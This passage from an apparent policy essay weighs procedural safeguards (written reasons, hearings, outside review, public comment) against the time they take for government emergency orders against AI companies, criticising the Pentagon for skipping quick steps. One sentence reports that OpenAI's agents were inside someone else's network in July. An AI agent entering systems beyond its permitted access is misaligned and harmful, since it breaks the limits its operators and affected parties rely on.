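| Written reasons, including milder options considered | One or two days |
| A chance for the company to reply in writing | Two or three days |
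| Approval by an official outside the dispute | A few days |
| Outside legal review | Up to ten days |
| Public comment | At least 45 days |
| A court's approval in advance | Weeks, unless judges are on call |
| A public inquiry | About two years |

The first five safeguards together take about a week, and the Pentagon had time for all of them in February. The 2010 law already required written findings that milder measures would not suffice, and Hegseth asserted this without discussing any such measures. The department's regulations called for its under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the negotiations, to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it himself. Since these safeguards take so little time, impatience is a more likely reason for skipping them than urgency.

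A few dangers are too urgent for even a week's delay. If agents are inside someone else's network, as OpenAI's were in July, officials should stop them first, then give the company a hearing within days, before someone who did not give the order. The order should still come with written reasons and an expiry date, because neither delays it.

Public comment and inquiries take time, so it matters when they happen. An agency can issue a temporary rule, take comments while it is in force, and let it lapse unless the agency answers them in the final version, as California's emergency procedure allows. This works for reporting categories and pauses in testing, which officials can reverse. It works badly for decisions that a later hearing cannot repair, such as recalling a model that hospitals rely on or overriding every state's law at once. For those, officials should hold the long consultation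 before an emergency, when delay does less harm.
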